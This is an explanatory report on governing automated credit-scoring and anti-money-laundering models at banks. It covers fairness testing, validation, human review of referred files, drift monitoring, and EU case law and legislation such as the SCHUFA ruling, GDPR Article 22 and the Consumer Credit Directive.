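A ratio of 0.67 means that a lender approving 60% of other applicants approves about 40% of the marginalised group. The neural network was more accurate but produced worse outcomes for the group. In adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts each applicant's group from the first model's results, and training penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. This raised the ratio to 0.84, and the model remained more accurate than the plain logistic regression. Reweighing, which changes how much each past loan counts in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. These results come from one lender, but they suggest that a bank should try such corrections before concluding that fairness would reduce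 accuracy too much.

The bank also has to choose what to equalise across groups. Chhun and colleagues distinguish equal approval rates, equal error rates, and equal reliability, where the same decision implies the same risk in every group. These aims conflict when groups differ in actual risk. Chhun and colleagues find no general requirement in French or EU law for equal approval rates in finance. They argue that directors and business managers should make the choice, which banks often leave to data scientists. Suppose this bank's directors choose equal error rates. The bank should then refuse similar shares of creditworthy women and creditworthy men.

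To test this, the bank needs to know applicants' traits. The banks and insurers that met with ACPR in 2025 mostly collected only gender, age and place of residence. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), a bank that uses sensitive data for such a test must pseudonymise them, restrict access to them, document its reasons and delete the data afterwards. The developers list every input they considered and record why they rejected the ones they did not use. They should stop if they cannot trace an input to its source or justify a strong proxy.

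### Independent validation

The validators receive the model's code, data and documentation. They rerun the developers' tests, try the model on more recent applications and look for groups it scores badly. Nearly all of this work is harder because wrongly declined applicants never had a loan to repay and so left no repayment record. The directors' fairness test has the same problem, because nobody knows which of the refused applicants were creditworthy.

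*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) provides a rare measurement of what such records leave out, using data from the Spanish microlending business of Monedo, an online lender. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way. Both rates are far higher than an ordinary bank would tolerate, but any lender that screens applicants will have some gap of this kind.

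The gap makes a model look better than it is. In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues tested a model on past borrowers, and about 1.4% of the loans it selected appeared likely to go bad. The figure was about 21% when they tested it on the full range of applicants. Estimating how the refused applicants would have behaved improved the model only modestly. Using such estimates to evaluate the model and set the acceptance rate was more promising, and the results suggested that profit could rise by about 8%.

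The bank could also approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. It earns €600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €5,400 on a default, so a loan to an applicant with a 13% risk of default costs it €180 on average, and 500 such loans cost €90,000. At a 30% risk, the average cost rises to €1,200 a loan. The bank would therefore probably run the experiment only just below the cut-off and learn little about riskier applicants. The experiment also raises an ethical objection, because about 65 of the 500 borrowers would default on loans that the bank made partly to gather information.

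Comparing groups' approval rates can miss large differences in how often they are refused. Lenders in the United States often use the 80% rule, which treats it as a warning sign when one group's approval rate is below 80% of another's. Suppose the model automatically approves 76% of men and 64% of women. The ratio is 0.84, so the model passes. But if it automatically declines 15% of men and 25% of women, women are two-thirds more likely to be refused immediately. Chhun and colleagues find no scientific basis for a universal threshold, and note that a consumer lender that approves 95% of applicants would almost never fail the 80% test.

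They recommend reporting a confidence interval for every fairness figure and estimating the smallest gap the test could detect. With 200 applicants in a group and an approval rate near 70%, validators would often miss a gap of less than about nine percentage points. Testing many groups can instead produce false alarms. Even if a model is perfectly fair, a standard test of 20 groups has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. Most firms in the ACPR workshops examined one trait at a time, so they could have overlooked a problem that affected only a combined group, such as older women.

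The validators record each finding, its seriousness and a deadline for fixing it. They should advise against launch if they cannot reproduce the developers' results, or if they find a large gap between groups that nobody can explain.

Banks in Deloitte's survey validated 39% of their models every year, 35% every two or three years, and the rest every five years, only once, or never. Figures for how long a validation takes are scarcer, and they tend to come from firms that sell ways to shorten it. Domino's *Reengineering model validation to unlock AI ROI*, a software vendor's page, mentions a bank that took eleven months to bring a finished model into production. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* estimates that automation could save 30 to 50% of validation time, but 36% of the banks in Deloitte's survey reported that automation had made no difference to efficiency.

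### Approval, cut-offs and the limits of referral

The credit risk committee sees the validators' findings and a forecast of how many applications each pair of cut-offs would approve, decline or refer. Chhun and colleagues point out that such settings can affect fairness as much as the algorithm. With cut-offs of 560 and 620, the system refers 10,000 files to officers, each with a provisional recommendation, and 1,500 of the recommendations are wrong. Officers correct 600 of the wrong recommendations (40%) and wrongly overturn 340 of the 8,500 correct ones (4%). Both percentages are assumptions, since experiments on reviewers give widely differing results.

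The review therefore removes a net 260 of the 5,000 errors across all applications. At 15 minutes a file, it takes 2,500 hours, or nearly ten hours for each error removed. Even officers who never made a mistake could correct at most 1,500 errors, because the other 3,500 are among applications that the system approves or declines by itself.

The right-hand columns of this table show what would happen if officers read every file in each group with the same skill.

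| Outcome | Applications | Wrong | Errors corrected | Sound results overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 70,000 | 2,100 (3%) | 840 | 2,716 | −1,876 |
| Declined automatically | 20,000 | 1,400 (7%) | 560 | 744 | −184 |
| Referred | 10,000 | 1,500 (15%) | 600 | 340 | +260 |

Officers with these rates reduce the number of errors only where more than about 9% of the results are wrong (0.04 ÷ 0.44). Below that share, they overturn more sound results than they correct wrong ones, even though they overturn only 4% of the sound results. Better information on the officer's screen could change both rates, and it would probably help more than having officers review more files.

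The calculation also gives all errors equal weight, which the committee may not accept. If officers read all the automatic declines, they would reverse 560 wrong refusals but approve 744 loans that the policy rules out. If the committee considers a wrong refusal at least a third worse than a wrong approval, the benefit outweighs the harm, before counting the 5,000 hours of reading. The minutes should record this judgement and the alternatives the committee considered, so that a later committee knows why the cut-off is 560. Approval should wait if the bank has no tested way to run without the model.

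### Daily review and the override log

Officers see the score, the main reasons for it, the supporting documents and the date of the register data. They can accept the recommendation, override it or ask the applicant for proof. They can also report recurring errors. If three outdated car loan records turn up in a week, someone should check the register feed, even if the officers have already corrected all three files.

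The bank logs every override with the original recommendation, the officer's decision, the reason and the evidence. Months later, staff add whether the borrower repaid. In this example, officers make 940 overrides a year, of which 600 are corrections and 340 are mistakes. If managers reward officers for making few overrides, the bank will lose some of the corrections. Rewarding them for making many will probably lead to more mistakes.

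The log does not contain the 900 errors that officers failed to correct. These errors are in the 9,060 files where officers agreed with the system, so almost one in ten of those agreements is wrong. Only reviewing a sample of those files would reveal this.

Incomplete reasons in the log also damage the next model. Suppose officers approve only freelancers who bring a signed contract for future work, but nobody records the contract in the data. These freelancers repay reliably, so a model trained on their loans will rate freelancers in general as safe, including those without contracts. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the same problem with manual refusals based on court judgments that were not among a model's inputs. Reason codes can give developers usable data on what officers know, but only if officers choose the true reason rather than the first item on the menu.

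A sudden change in how often officers override the model can justify pausing it. If officers normally overturn 9% of recommendations and the figure rises to 20% in a week, the responsible manager should find out whether the applicants, the officers or the data have changed.

### What sampling, complaints and monitoring add

The 1,400 wrong declines never reach an officer, but the bank can estimate how common they are from a random sample of declined files. Each quarter, a checker takes 400 automatic declines and compares the inputs with the original documents. If 28 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 7%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 400), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 4.5% and 9.5%. Over a year, that would be between 900 and 1,900 people wrongly refused. Halving the margin would require a sample of 1,600 files.

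The sample is useful mainly because it reveals the causes of errors. If outdated register entries affect 2% of all declines, they account for 400 of the 1,400 errors. Repairing the feed would prevent more errors each year than the net 260 that officers remove in 2,500 hours. Checking the four samples would take 1,600 hours a year at an hour a file.

People who complain may know something the bank does not, such as the date they repaid a car loan. But their complaints concern only loans the bank wrongly refused. The 2,100 people whose loans the bank should have refused have little reason to complain, although some will later fall behind on payments.

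Default rates reveal such problems late. For a quicker signal, banks commonly use the population stability index, which compares the share of applications in each score band with the share they expected:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share, a is the actual share, and the sum runs over all bands. The formula is the same as for information value, except that it compares two periods instead of defaulters and repayers. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

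Suppose the declined, referred and approved shares move from 20, 10 and 70% to 30, 12 and 58%. The three bands contribute about 0.041, 0.004 and 0.023, or roughly 0.07 in total. That total does not trigger an alarm, although the share of applicants who are automatically refused has risen by half, which means 10,000 more refusals over a year.

The usual thresholds have little theoretical support because they ignore the number of applications. With 8,000 applications in a month, compared with 100,000 in the base year, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.0003 across three bands. A value of 0.07 therefore almost certainly reflects a real change. Using ten score bands might reveal more of it, since merging bands can only lower the index. A separate alarm on the decline rate would be simpler and would have gone off in this case.

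Neither alarm identifies the cause. An input may have stopped arriving, or a recession may have brought in riskier applicants, in which case the model is doing what the bank wants. The monitoring team needs to compare the individual inputs, sample the new declines and keep a dated note of its conclusion. Developers know the model best, but if they do this work, they may be reluctant to report that the model is failing. In Deloitte's survey, developers monitored the models wholly or partly at 30% of banks, and validators at only 10%.

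### Retraining or a supplier's update

When monitoring shows that the model has become less accurate, developers can retrain it on newer loans. The responsible manager then has to decide whether the result is a minor revision or effectively a new model that needs full validation. If a model keeps learning during use, this decision recurs for as long as the model is in use. In the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*, OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, says it expects banks to set their own criteria for when such a model has materially changed.

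A bank can compare the two versions by running the new one in the background for a month while the old one continues to decide. It should compare individual decisions as well as totals, because the totals can stay the same when the decisions change. Among the month's roughly 8,000 applicants, the new version might approve 70%, just as before, but reject 500 people the old one accepted and accept 500 it rejected. The stability index for the three outcomes would be zero. Validators should read files from both groups to find out which applicants lost out under the new version and why.

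Changes can also come from outside the bank. In March 2022, an error at Equifax, one of the three large US credit agencies, gave hundreds of thousands of consumers inaccurate scores, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer advocacy group. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, traced the problem to "test code" that Equifax had put on a live scoring server (*Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*). The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) adds that the wrong scores and related data went to lenders. Equifax had to pay a $15 million penalty, which also covered its poor handling of consumer disputes.

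Careful officers at the lenders could have done little about this, because a wrong score looks like a correct one. A more promising safeguard is for the bank to send a fixed set of test files through the live system every morning and stop automatic decisions if any score changes without explanation. The test doesn't require access to the supplier's code, which the supplier may refuse to share. But the supplier must accept the test files, so the bank should require this in the contract, along with advance notice of updates.

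In IT Finanzmagazin, the professional association Isaca estimates that correcting a biased scoring model takes months, because the bank has to revise data and internal processes as well as retrain the model. In the meantime, the bank can adjust cut-offs without changing the model. Chhun and colleagues caution that setting different cut-offs for different groups may raise legal or ethical questions, and that correcting a gap between men and women can widen one between age groups. The manager keeps the old version, the comparison and the reasons for the change. If the new version performs worse after launch, the bank can return to the old one within hours.

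### Suspension with a manual fallback

The manager responsible for the model should write down the criteria for suspending it before anything goes wrong. One might be 40 or more wrong refusals in a sample of 400, which would happen by chance less than once in 50 samples if the true rate were still 7%. Another might be an unexplained change in the scores of the test files. Without such criteria, managers have to argue about what counts as serious while the system keeps refusing people.

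The number of officers determines what the bank can achieve by suspending the model. Based on 250 working days a year, the bank receives 400 applications a day and refers 40 to officers. Two officers, each with six hours a day for reading files, can handle 48. If the bank suspended the model completely, it would need about 17 officers to read every application. With two, the backlog would grow by roughly 350 applications a day and reach about 3,500 after two weeks.

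A partial suspension is easier to sustain. If the fault causes only wrong refusals, as the outdated register does, the bank can continue automatic approvals and hold the 80 daily declines for officers. With the usual referrals, that makes 120 files a day, or 30 hours of reading, which five officers can manage. The bank could train three people from other departments and have them practise on old files twice a year. Their error rate without the model is also worth measuring in advance, because a slow manual process is not necessarily more accurate.

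Returning to the previous model is quicker than either option, but it only works if that model does not have the same fault. An older scorecard that takes data from the same register would still have refused the woman with the repaid loan.

During the suspension, staff log when it began, who ordered it, which applications they held and what they told applicants. Someone other than the developer should confirm the repair before automatic declines resume. Once they resume, staff should check the first few hundred decisions by hand.

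### Retirement and the correction of past decisions

After several years, the bank replaces the model. The committee first has to find out who else relies on the model's scores, since the departments that set card limits or estimate loan losses may use them in their own calculations. Mondaq's *Model risk governance for financial institutions*, a legal commentary, lists the main steps under the Canadian guideline as notifying those affected, keeping the retired model as a benchmark or fallback, and monitoring downstream effects. Under the same guideline, OSFI expects banks to keep retired models in their inventory for a reasonable period.

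To keep the old model usable as a fallback, the bank needs its code, the software it runs on, current data and people who remember how to operate it. After perhaps a year or two, the model will be too out of date to make decisions, but staff may still need it to reconstruct a disputed refusal.

Switching the model off does not correct its past decisions. Suppose the bank discovers the register problem only at the end of the model's three-year life, when it has affected about 1,200 people. Staff can search for declined applicants whose recorded debts included a loan they had already repaid, correct the inputs and recalculate their scores, but they then have to contact each person. Automatic approval would be reckless because incomes and debts will have changed, so the bank might offer a quick new assessment and consider compensating anyone who had to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

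All this is possible only if the inputs still exist. If the bank deleted them after six months, it could identify only about 200 of the 1,200 people. But keeping every applicant's financial data for years creates privacy risks. A reasonable compromise might be to store the inputs behind each refusal separately, allow access only for complaints and corrections, and set a firm date for deletion.

Correcting an error can take longer than many models stay in use. Equifax acknowledged its error in 2022. The lawsuit over it did not reach a $100 million settlement agreement until August 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that wrong scores may have led lenders to refuse people credit or charge them more. By the time of the agreement, many of the affected applicants had presumably found other loans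 or given up.

A retired model also affects its successor through the training data, which contain repayment histories only for people the old model or an officer approved. If the old model wrongly refused most freelancers, the new one will have few examples of freelancers who repaid. Developers should therefore receive the old model's cut-offs, its override log and the list of corrected refusals before training begins.

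## The SCHUFA rulings: when a human decision is human in name only

The bank in the worked example calculated its own scores, but many lenders buy them from a credit agency. When such a lender refuses someone, the agency can say it only supplied a number, and the lender can say it cannot explain a number it did not calculate. A woman identified in court papers as OQ faced this problem in Germany, and her complaint led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment by the Court of Justice of the EU on when a credit score is itself an automated decision.

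SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

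OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. The judges ruled on 7 December 2023, more than five years after she complained.

### Article 22 step by step

The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Paragraph 1 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Three conditions must hold for this right to apply: there is a decision, it was based solely on automated processing, and its effect on the person is serious. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The refusal that the woman with the old car loan received within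 a minute meets all three conditions.

The Court reads paragraph 1 as a prohibition, so a company can breach it even if nobody objects. The 20,000 automatic declines a year in the worked example are therefore unlawful unless an exception applies.

Paragraph 2 contains three exceptions. A company may automate a decision that is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. A lender would naturally rely on the contract exception, but whether automation is "necessary" is debatable, because the bank could have people read all 400 daily applications if it employed about 17 officers instead of two. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when an applicant cannot get a loan without ticking the box.

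Paragraph 3 adds safeguards for decisions that rest on a contract or consent. The person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a company relies on national law instead, that law must provide suitable safeguards. According to the Court, these include the same three rights, as well as sound statistical methods and measures to correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. Paragraph 4 largely bars the use of sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

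### Why the score was already a decision

The Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency takes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". SCHUFA had argued that it prepared decisions and lenders took them. The Court found the term "decision" broad enough to include a calculated probability of repayment, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. Whether the score had a serious effect depended on how lenders used it, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient.

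The judges also considered what would follow if only the lender's refusal counted as the automated decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it would not have taken that decision. The lender might have to give applicants the explanation but generally could not, because it does not have the information.

That argument is more convincing than the one about the meaning of "decision", because in ordinary language a probability is only evidence for a decision. The ruling also makes the legal status of SCHUFA's work depend on companies SCHUFA does not control. The same score could count as an automated decision if a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, but only as information if the bank reads the whole file. SCHUFA can ask its clients how they use the score, but it cannot easily check their answers. Even so, the opposite ruling would have let any lender and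 agency avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

The Court did not say how much influence counts as strong. Comparing applicants with similar incomes and debts on either side of a cut-off would help show the score's influence. If a bank lends to 80% of those just above the cut-off and 5% of those just below, the score is almost certainly causing the difference. A high refusal rate among people with low scores is weaker evidence, since many of them may also have low incomes that an officer would have noticed anyway.

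Once the score counts as a decision, the agency also needs an exception to the prohibition on automated decisions. The Wiesbaden court saw only one national law that might authorise SCHUFA's scoring, Paragraph 31 of the German data protection act. It allows companies to use a score if, among other things, the data behind it are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and do not consist only of addresses. The court doubted that this was sufficient, because the paragraph regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court and warned that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would be violating the prohibition.

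The judgment closes a gap in data protection law that remains open in the AI Act, under which a bank that only compares a purchased score with a cut-off may have no oversight duties. But the judgment only partly solves the applicant's problem, because someone at the agency can delete a repaid car loan from the applicant's file and recalculate the score, but only the lender can grant the new loan. The Court did not decide whether the lender's refusal is a second automated decision with its own right to human intervention.

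### Three credit officers

A lender can avoid the prohibition by having a person take the decision, so it matters what that person does. Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in February 2018, require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies an automatic result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

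Suppose three officers handle referred applications, and one of them confirms every recommendation. On paper he can change it, but he sees only the score and spends forty seconds on each file. He fails the test because he does not look at the relevant data, and his signature does not turn the refusal into a human decision. Agreement alone would not prove this, but in the worked example 15% of the recommendations on referred files are wrong. The chance that 50 randomly chosen files contain no error is 0.85^50, or about 0.03%, so an officer who confirms 50 in a row has almost certainly missed at least one wrong recommendation.

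Another officer reads the documents and notices that the applicant has repaid her car loan. The officer can only escalate the file to a manager, not change the recommendation, so her own involvement fails the test for lack of authority. The arrangement as a whole may still pass if the manager reads the file and can approve the loan before the bank replies to the applicant. If the bank sends the refusal before the manager reviews the file, no person has made the decision, even though the officer read the documents. Files the officer does not escalate are harder to classify. Her choice not to escalate affects the outcome if managers usually act on her escalations, but hardly matters if they usually ignore them.

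The last officer can approve the loan himself. He sees the applicant's documents and the date of the register data, knows the model's weaknesses and has 15 minutes for each file. His decisions are human even when he agrees with the model. He would find it harder to pass the test with a score bought from an agency that keeps its factors secret. He could weigh the score against payslips and bank statements, but could not tell whether it already reflected them.

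Even this officer does not change the legal position of the 20,000 applicants whom the system declines without referring them.

Human involvement can also leave an applicant with fewer rights. If the system automatically refuses her because of an outdated register entry, Article 22 lets her demand human intervention and contest the decision. If an officer with real authority reads the same entry, misses the error and refuses her, Article 22 no longer applies and she loses both rights, although she can still ask the bank to correct the data.

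### How SCHUFA and lenders responded

After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its clients treat the score as important but not usually as the only deciding factor. That does not address the Court's standard, which is whether the lender draws strongly on the score. A bank that also checks whether the applicant is an adult with a German address still draws strongly on the score, because the outcome depends on it in nearly every case.

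Lenders that buy scores can have an officer weigh them alongside other information, or they can keep the decision automated and rely on a legal exception, with the safeguards it requires. A bank can easily claim to do the first by adding a field for "other factors considered" to its form, and outsiders would need its refusal rates around the cut-off to know whether its decisions had changed.

SCHUFA has since introduced a simpler score that adds up points for twelve criteria, and consumers can look it up. This helps people find out what counted against them, but it does not show how much weight a particular lender gives the score.

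### What a refused customer must be told

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

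An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself adequately. CK tried to enforce that decision, but the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, held that the agency had already done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further. She went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also give CK a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

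The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, it had to explain the difference.

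The judges derived this from the safeguards in Article 22. People cannot usefully contest a decision or give their view of it if they do not know the reasons. Following the Court's suggestion, the bank could tell the woman with the old car loan that she would have scored 600 without it, and that an officer would then have read her application.

However, a bank can usually find several changes that would have altered the result. It might truthfully tell her that another €400 of monthly income would have raised her score to 600. She would then probably give up, and the error would remain. The Court did not say which changes a company must mention. A lender that wants its explanations to reveal mistakes should name the facts that lowered the score most, and put those an applicant can check, such as debts and missed payments, before advice on how to score better next time. Applicants can also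 use the general right of access to their data to check the entries.

Companies usually object to fuller disclosure on the grounds of trade secrecy. The Court did not dismiss this objection, but a company can no longer decide the matter for itself. It must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did. This procedure protects legitimate secrets but is slow. CK's dispute began over a phone contract, and the Court's ruling came more than five years after she won her first case.

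### The right to human intervention in consumer credit

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), known as the Consumer Credit Directive, removes the odd side effect of Article 22. Under Article 18(8), the right to human intervention applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. An applicant therefore has this right even if an officer has read her file, as long as a model was used in the assessment.

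| | GDPR, Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The decision is solely automated and has serious effects | The credit assessment involves automated processing |
| Is automation allowed? | Only under one of three exceptions | Yes, with a right to human intervention |
| Who must respond | Whoever took the automated decision, possibly the credit agency | The lender |
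| What the applicant can obtain | Human intervention and a chance to give her view and contest the decision | An explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review of the assessment and the decision |

When a lender rejects an application, it must tell the consumer without delay. Where applicable, it must also tell her that the assessment was based on automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. Without this notice, few people would know they could ask for a human assessment.

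Article 18 also requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information, verify it appropriately and keep records of it, so a bank cannot simply blame the register for an outdated entry. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, so a reviewer needs evidence to reverse a refusal, such as proof that the car loan is closed. The assessment also must not rest exclusively on credit history. A lender that looks only at a score built from past payments would risk breaching this rule, even if an officer signed every refusal.

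However, Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not require a different person to carry it out. A bank could return the file to the officer who refused it, who could review it on the same screen in the same forty seconds. The data protection authorities wrote their test of meaningful involvement for Article 22, but it would be a sensible minimum here too, because a review means little if the reviewer cannot change the decision.

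Member states had to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Consumers depend on those laws because a directive generally does not bind private lenders directly. In Germany, according to slides by Muller, the draft bill included all the directive's duties on creditworthiness assessments but did not specify the duty to explain credit decisions. If national laws remain that vague, courts may well draw on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, although it interprets a different law.

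### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal was in the data part of its Digital Omnibus package, which is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The three exceptions might have looked much the same, but companies would no longer have started from the presumption that automation is forbidden.

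Member states resisted the new structure, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, confirmed that the next version kept the prohibition. That version retained one clarification in a recital, the part of a law that explains its provisions, saying that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision. A Council of the EU (2026) draft from May added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

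For the bank in the worked example, that recital would largely settle the argument about the 17 officers. The bank could defend its automatic declines as necessary for lending without showing that people could not read the files. Applicants would still have the right to human intervention after a decline.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expected the European Parliament to settle its own position in February. The institutions can begin negotiating only after Parliament has done so, and the existing Article 22 applies until they produce a law.

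### Review on request and oversight built in beforehand

The right to human intervention helps people who use it. In the worked example, 1,400 of the 20,000 automatic declines are wrong, 400 of them because of outdated register entries. Suppose the refusal letter says only that the score was too low, and 3% of those refused, or 600 people, ask for a review. If applicants cannot tell whether the bank made a mistake, only about 42 of the 600 will have been wrongly refused. Officers who correct 40% of errors would help 17 of those 42. If the same officers overturn 4% of correct declines, they would also approve 22 loans that the policy rules out.

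Now suppose the letter names the car loan. If half of the 400 people with an outdated entry recognise the mistake and send proof of repayment, the bank receives 200 well-founded requests, and an officer can settle most of them by reading one document. The officers need no more skill than before, because the applicants supply the fact they were missing.

Repairing the register feed before launch would have spared all 400, including those who never write to a bank. This is the advantage of oversight built into the system's design, which Article 14 of the AI Act will require for credit scoring from December 2027. Its weakness is that designers must anticipate what might go wrong. They could foresee that a register lags behind events, but not that one applicant's former landlord reported a debt in the wrong name. The applicant is probably the only person who can point out the error, so a bank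 needs a way to hear from her however carefully it designed the model.

A review can also come too late. Three weeks after a refusal, someone who needed the money for a car repair may already have borrowed it at a higher rate. The bank has to catch wrong approvals before it signs the contract, because under Article 18(7) of the Consumer Credit Directive, a lender cannot cancel a loan or change it to the borrower's detriment because it assessed her creditworthiness incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information.

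## Fraud and money-laundering alerts: heavy automation outside the high-risk list

A customer whose bank blocks his account may get no explanation, whereas a refused borrower at least learns of the refusal and can ask for a review. Suppose a man sells a camper van for €18,000 and sends half the money the same day to his sister abroad, who co-owned it. The bank's software raises an alert because money launderers also move large sums in and straight out again. If the bank freezes his account on a Friday, his rent payment will fail on Monday.

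### From alert to report

Before opening an account, banks verify the customer's identity, check sanctions lists and predict how the customer will use the account. They then compare payments with that prediction for as long as the account stays open. Older systems apply fixed rules, such as an alert for every cash deposit above a certain sum. Newer ones use machine learning to weigh many features of a customer's behaviour together. The Dutch Banking Association (NVB) expects machine learning to reduce false alarms and reveal complex patterns that rules miss.

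Bank staff have much less time to deal with suspected fraud than with suspected money laundering. An instant payment in the EU must arrive within ten seconds, so software must block a suspicious one by itself, and an analyst can only release it later. Laundering alerts often concern payments that have already gone through. An analyst reads the customer's file, perhaps asks for an invoice, and either closes the alert with a reason or escalates it. An investigator may then report the case to the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that analyses such reports for the police and prosecutors. The bank may also restrict or close the account.

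### Why analysts' time is the limit

Most alerts turn out to be false. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, puts the average share at roughly 90 to 95%. Figures for individual banks are rare and tend to come from companies that sell products to reduce false alerts. *Large Tier 1 Bank reduces false positives and uncovers new AML patterns*, from the software vendor ThetaRay, describes an Asia-Pacific bank with more than 75,000 alerts a year, over 95% of them false.

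Even a good model can produce such rates, because laundering is so rare. Suppose 500 of a bank's million monthly payments involve laundering, and its model flags 90% of those but only 1% of the legitimate ones. The model raises 450 correct alerts and 9,995 false ones, so almost 96% of its alerts are false.

At half an hour each, 75,000 alerts take 37,500 hours, or all the reading time of about 25 analysts. If the bank lowers its thresholds to catch more, the analysts still have the same number of hours. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 3,750 of the alerts deserve a report and analysts recognise 80% of those, or 3,000. If lower thresholds double the alerts and raise the number that deserve a report to 5,000, analysts have 15 minutes for each alert. If they now recognise only 55% of those that deserve a report, they find 2,750, fewer than before. *Detecting Financial Crimes* also names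 missed chances to investigate high-value alerts as a consequence of false ones. Nordic banks told the consultancy EY that they expected the number of alerts to rise over the next two years.

False alarms also make careless work hard to detect. An analyst who closes every alert unread is right 95% of the time. In the loan example, an officer who confirmed 50 recommendations in a row had almost certainly missed an error. Here, about one in 13 runs of 50 alerts contains no real case, so 50 closures in a row are only weak evidence of carelessness. To detect it, a manager would have to reread closed alerts or mix known cases into the queue.

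The false-positive rate depends on the analysts, because banks usually count an alert as false when an analyst closes it. If eight alerts in 100 deserve a report and analysts recognise only five, the bank records a false-positive rate of 95%, although the true rate is 92%. A model trained on those decisions will learn to treat the three missed cases as innocent. A report does not prove a crime either, and the consultancy McKinsey estimates that 80 to 90% of suspicious activity reports lead to no action, according to FF News.

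Analysts also never see the payments that raise no alert. *Laundromats*, a study from Delft University of Technology, describes rule-based alerts as biased towards the risks banks already assume. Random sampling works well for declined loans but is of little use here. In the example with a million payments, only about one in 20,000 unflagged payments is a missed case (50 of some 990,000). A bank would do better to sample payments that scored just below the threshold, or to test the system with invented laundering schemes.

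### What the fraud exception covers

The AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring leaves out systems that detect financial fraud. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission limits this exception to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. For example, software that spots forged identity documents or altered payslips stays outside the category even if the lender uses its output in a credit assessment.

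A false fraud flag can therefore cost someone a loan without triggering the Act's oversight duties. The boundary between fraud detection and credit scoring is also unclear. Creditworthiness includes willingness to pay, and someone who borrows with no intention of repaying is both unwilling to pay and committing fraud. A lender could describe a model that predicts this behaviour as either type of system, so supervisors would need to examine its training data and how the lender uses its output.

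Anti-money-laundering systems are not covered by the exception, because the Commission regards them as unrelated to financial fraud and because other EU laws already govern them. They are still usually not high-risk, since they do not assess creditworthiness. A system that also assessed creditworthiness would be high-risk.

The software that held the camper van money would also fall outside the credit category, even without the fraud exception, because it does not judge whether anyone can repay a loan. The Commission counts bank accounts and payment services among essential private services, but that matters only when a provider assesses creditworthiness before offering them. To protect people with blocked accounts, lawmakers would have to delete the exception and add a new category to the high-risk list.

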